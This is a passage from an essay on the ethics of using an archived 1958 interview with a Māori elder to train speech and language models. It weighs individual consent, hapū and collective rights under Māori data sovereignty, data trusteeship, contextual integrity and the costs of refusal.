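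This approach lets people decide for themselves. O'Neill pointed out that if people needed their relatives' agreement before seeking information about their own genes, relatives could stop them from learning about their own health. Similarly, cousins in Auckland might stop a granddaughter from using the tape to build a language tool for her children.

O'Neill's argument also explains why the archive can't rely on what the speaker agreed to in 1958. People consent to an action under a particular description, and their consent doesn't carry over to other descriptions of it or to its consequences. Someone may want to meet the new mayor but not the driver who ran over their dog, even if the mayor is that driver. The speaker agreed to talk to a man from the radio. The recording made it possible to train a model on her words, but she didn't agree to the training.

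Her family's silence since then does not amount to agreement either. O'Neill warned that if silence counts as consent, people have consented to everything they never actively opposed. They may not have noticed what was happening, or may have feared the consequences of objecting.

Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, treat consent as a way of waiving obligations that already exist. A patient's consent permits a surgeon to do what would otherwise be assault. If the patient can't consent, the surgeon still needs a good reason to operate, such as an emergency. Likewise, an archive that can't ask the speaker for consent still has to work out what it owes her before it considers the benefits of breaking that obligation.

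Whether anyone can owe a dead woman anything is a hard question, since she can't suffer or find out. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that some of a person's interests, such as their interest in a good name, survive their death. That would explain why breaking a deathbed promise seems to wrong the person who died. A more modest argument is that the living want others to keep faith with them after they die. This argument has a practical side for archives. *Of Provenance and Privacy* (Bingo, 2011) mentions the worry that donors will withhold useful records from an archive they don't trust to protect people's privacy.

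Either argument supports respecting the speaker's purpose in making the recording. She knew that strangers would hear her on the radio, so privacy is a weak objection to using most of the tape. If she talked so that her grandchildren would know the language, the station's recogniser suits her purpose well, and better than the company's model does. This reasoning needs caution because speakers who have died can't correct a mistaken account of what they wanted. A company could easily decide that every elder in its dataset wanted its product to help te reo flourish.

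Weighing harms also requires knowing what they are. In a chapter of *Group Privacy* (2017), edited by Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, Nathaniel Raymond argued that organisations should find out what harm a project might do before starting it, and should stop if they can't judge the harm with reasonable certainty. He had helped to run a project that used satellite images to report on threats to civilians in Sudan, where it was impossible to ask each person for consent. Under his rule the station could probably go ahead, because it can retrain a small model if something goes wrong. The company probably couldn't, because nobody knows what people will do with a general model in five years, and nobody can reliably remove a genealogy from it.

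### The speaker's people

Advocates of Māori data sovereignty hold that groups, as well as individuals, can have rights. Much of what the speaker said belongs to others too, because her great-grandparents were also theirs and the loss of the land is part of the hapū's history. The hapū existed before the state and had its own rules about knowledge, and it didn't give up its authority when one member talked to a producer. A developer therefore needs the hapū's consent, even if it promises large benefits.

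Philosophers of group privacy have defended part of this claim without relying on te Tiriti. Luciano Floridi argues in *Group Privacy* that a group can hold rights as a group, in addition to its members' individual rights. *Big Data and Large Numbers of People*, a short statement of his argument, gives the example of self-determination, which belongs to a whole nation. Technology has made the question more pressing because large companies can draw conclusions about groups, as Kukutai noted, so protecting each person's data separately isn't enough.

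Critics reply that groups are artefacts and that only individual people exist. Floridi answers that what counts as a group depends on how someone chooses to analyse a society, and that a good purpose can justify the choice. This answer is too broad to help the archive much, because it also covers groups on whose behalf nobody could consent, such as everyone a company's software identifies as owning a certain car. A hapū has meetings, leaders and customs for reaching decisions, so an archive can ask it for consent.

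According to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), Taylor and Floridi also make the stronger claim that individual consent is meaningless when the subject of the data is a group. That seems right for the genealogy on the tape but wrong for the remark about the cousin, where the cousin's children have a better claim to decide than the rest of the hapū.

*Protecting Māori data* (Watts and Kukutai, 2025) proposes a code under New Zealand's Privacy Act that would require independent Māori oversight, and free, prior and informed consent for using whakapapa (genealogy) or information about dead Māori. Watts and Kukutai explain that whakapapa is tapu because it connects people to their ancestors, to other living things and to the gods. On that account, a genealogy could still need protection long after everyone named in it had died, which is hard to explain if privacy protects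 only the person described.

In the 2019 lecture *Māori Data Sovereignty*, Maui Hudson of Local Contexts distinguished social licence from cultural licence. An organisation has social licence to use data when individuals are confident that it will behave acceptably, and cultural licence when iwi and other Māori groups, through their representatives, share that confidence. If four-fifths of New Zealanders trusted the company with old tapes, it would have a social licence, even if everyone in the recorded speaker's hapū objected. Ministers who rely on opinion polls could therefore miss the objection that matters most.

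In Hudson's view, individuals should still consent to the inclusion of their data in a larger collection, and collectives should govern how others use that collection. How much governance is needed depends on the answers to ten questions, including how sensitive the data is, whether the new use is in the spirit of the original purpose, and whether the user already has a relationship with the data. For highly sensitive data, Māori should have control or a partnership. Less sensitive data might require only consulting Māori or telling them about the use, and the least sensitive could be open to everyone.

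On this scale, the archive could release the story of the flood freely but would need the hapū's agreement for the genealogy. The station would also have a stronger case than the company for using the same tape, because it already has a relationship with the people recorded on it. The scale largely answers the objection that collective consent would apply to every rainfall table and street map.

The harder objection is about where the people who speak for a hapū get their authority. Elections are one source, but few people vote with archival recordings in mind. Tikanga offers another. Watts and Kukutai cite the legal scholars Quince and Houghton, who describe how tohunga (experts) held and regulated knowledge on behalf of whānau, hapū and iwi. The tohunga's authority came from knowledge and responsibility. A descendant in Sydney might reasonably ask why an expert she has never met should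 decide for her, though she might ask the same about her member of parliament.

The size of the group matters too. In *The Māori Data Privacy Framework*, Clark, Kukutai and colleagues (2025) tested a privacy framework from the point of view of one hapū, Ngāti Tiipa, one of 33 iwi and hapū in the Waikato confederation. People in the speaker's own hapū are more likely than others in the confederation to recognise the names on the tape and to suffer if someone misuses them, though a company would find it more convenient to sign a single agreement with the whole confederation. It seems best to ask the smallest group that shares an interest in each passage: her whānau about the family stories, and the hapū about the land and the genealogy. If she accused a neighbouring hapū of taking the land, the archive should ask them as well.

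Members of the group would often disagree. Suppose 150 descendants want the company to have the tape and 30 object. Majority rule would treat a yes and a no as equal, but only a no can be reversed. After a yes, the 30 could never get the tape out of the model, while after a no the 150 could still listen to the tape and try to persuade the rest of the hapū next year. A decision to allow training should therefore need much broader agreement than a decision to wait.

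Giving every descendant a veto would go too far, because one estranged nephew could block the station permanently. The archive could often leave out the passage he objected to and supply the rest. Collective consent would also be less obstructive here than in O'Neill's genetic example, because a refusal would keep the tape out of models without stopping the granddaughter from listening to it, quoting it or learning from it. It would still stop her from building her tool, which would be a real loss for her.

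### Trustees instead of consent

An archive could manage all this for one tape, but the company wants 3,001, which might name 50,000 people. Some critics conclude that consent is the wrong tool at this scale. They would let trustees decide, with a legal duty to act for the people in the records.

Asking more people more carefully would not solve the problem. O'Neill argued that detailed forms and elaborate safeguards can make informed consent harder, because people then have to understand the safeguards as well as the proposal. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, similarly objected that even clearer privacy notices depend on individuals understanding every fact relevant to their choice. If 50,000 families were sent a form explaining model weights, resale and future products, those who signed would not understand much of what they were agreeing to.

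Trustees would owe duties that didn't depend on those signatures. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* describes a proposal by the American legal scholar Daniel Solove, who calls most consent "murky". Solove would give data holders a duty of loyalty and duties not to go against people's reasonable expectations or create unreasonable risk. Jack Balkin, another legal scholar, would treat data holders as fiduciaries, who must put the people they serve first, as lawyers do.

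*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applied the idea to AI by proposing a public trust for training data. It reports no existing trust of that kind, though the Choral Data Trust has since tried one on a small scale. Trustees could negotiate over all 3,001 tapes at once, pay a lawyer to read the contract, inspect the company's work and sue if it broke the terms, and no family could do all of that alone.

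Trustees would need a standard for deciding, and Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers one. On this theory, people's privacy is safe when information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from. Consent is one possible condition for moving information; others include confidentiality, payment and a legal requirement. Putting public court records online leaves the information the same but greatly changes who can receive it and on what terms. The theory can therefore challenge the argument that nothing changes because the records were already public.

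In 1958 the speaker talked to a producer about her own people, for a radio audience. If the company gets the tape, the subject and the words are the same, but a business receives them in bulk and sells what it makes from them. Nissenbaum would treat that as a breach on its face, but would then have the trustees ask who gains and loses, whether the change is fair, and whether it serves the purposes of the original setting. If the programme existed to keep te reo in use, the station's request would pass more easily than the company's.

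The theory fits AI training imperfectly. A university could receive the tape so that a student can listen to it or so that a laboratory can train a model on it, and the sender, recipient, subject, kind of information and terms might be the same in both cases. Nissenbaum's colleague Anupam Datta has suggested adding a category for use, and Nissenbaum has come to think this may be necessary. Archives need that category because the same recipient can use a tape in very different ways.

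It also conflicts with the ordinary work of an archive. Bingo, an archivist, applied Nissenbaum's theory to donated papers and observed that archiving usually breaks the original norms, since it moves private documents into a public place. One example was a collection of letters that men had written in confidence to the travel writer Patrick Balfour, Lord Kinross. Some of the writers were gay men who were still alive and may have been hiding their sexuality. Opening the letters could expose them, but it could also preserve a poorly documented part of history. Bingo used the theory to spot risks but kept a presumption in favour of access, so the archivist had to justify any restriction. That presumption is sensible for readers, whose visits can stop when an archive finds a mistake, but much less sensible for training.

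Nissenbaum favours established norms by default, though she recognises that critics may see them as whatever suited the powerful. In a colonial archive, officials established many of the norms, so trustees who followed them would consider it normal to collect Māori knowledge and open it to everyone.

The main danger of trusteeship is that the trustees may serve someone else. In nineteenth-century Taranaki, the government put Māori reserves under the Public Trustee, who leased them to settlers. The leases became perpetual in 1892, and the rents fell far behind the value of the land. The owners had a trustee with a legal duty to them and still lost the use of their land for generations. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, a paper in medical ethics, accepts O'Neill's criticism of consent but finds the proposed replacement inadequate.

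A defender of trusteeship could answer that the Taranaki owners didn't choose their trustee and couldn't remove him. O'Neill asked more of a trustworthy institution, which should give people simple ways to check that what they agreed to is what happens and to hold those in charge to account. Hapū that could appoint and dismiss the trustees of their tapes would be consenting to the people who decide instead of to each decision. Trusteeship would then be a way of exercising collective authority, and it would lose most of its appeal as an alternative to consent.

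However, checking is harder with AI than with a genetic database. A descendant can't tell by listening to a model whether it was trained on material from her great-grandmother. Trustees would have to refuse any company that wouldn't show them its list of training files.

### What refusal would cost

Refusal does harm, some of it to people who had no part in the decision. If many hapū withheld their tapes, speech software would continue to handle te reo badly. Whisper makes far more mistakes in Māori than in English. People whose phones can't recognise their te reo will use English, and children will notice. Delay also does harm, because a native speaker of 85 can't wait ten years for a hapū and a company to agree.

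The archive should tell the family about these costs. O'Neill writes of informed dissent as well as informed consent, and a refusal can rest on ignorance just as an agreement can. The archive should also tell them how little one refusal may change. Commercial speech tools for te reo have improved without this tape and will probably keep improving.

The other drawback is that if developers have Land Court minutes, settlers' newspapers and departmental reports but no interviews with people like the speaker, their models will tend to describe the loss of her land as officials did. Someone who asks a chatbot about it in 2030 may never learn that the hapū remembered it differently.

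Training a general model on the tape would do little to correct this, since one interview counts for almost nothing among billions of pages. A search tool would do more, because it could find the interview, quote the speaker and name the source. The family could also still withdraw the recording. A speech recogniser, however, can't learn to understand her dialect from a search index. The argument from what is lost when people refuse is therefore strong for the station's recogniser, moderate for a company's and weak for a general model that is supposed to know more history.

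Of the four views, the community's claim best explains who should decide about this tape. The archive should play the recording to the whānau and hapū, explain both requests and pay for the meetings. If they broadly agree, the archive should give the station everything except the remark about the cousin. The company should need the same people's agreement, and it would have more to explain, including who could buy the model and why nobody could withdraw the tape later.

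If the archive can't find the speaker's people, trustees appointed by iwi could release the tape for a model that its owner can delete and retrain, but withhold it from one that nobody can withdraw. The trustees should also keep looking for the family.

Parliament would still set and fund these rules, and might sometimes need to overrule a refusal. This would most likely happen when a neighbouring hapū needed the speaker's account of the land as evidence for its own claim. But the hapū's lawyers would only need to listen to the tape, not train a model on it.
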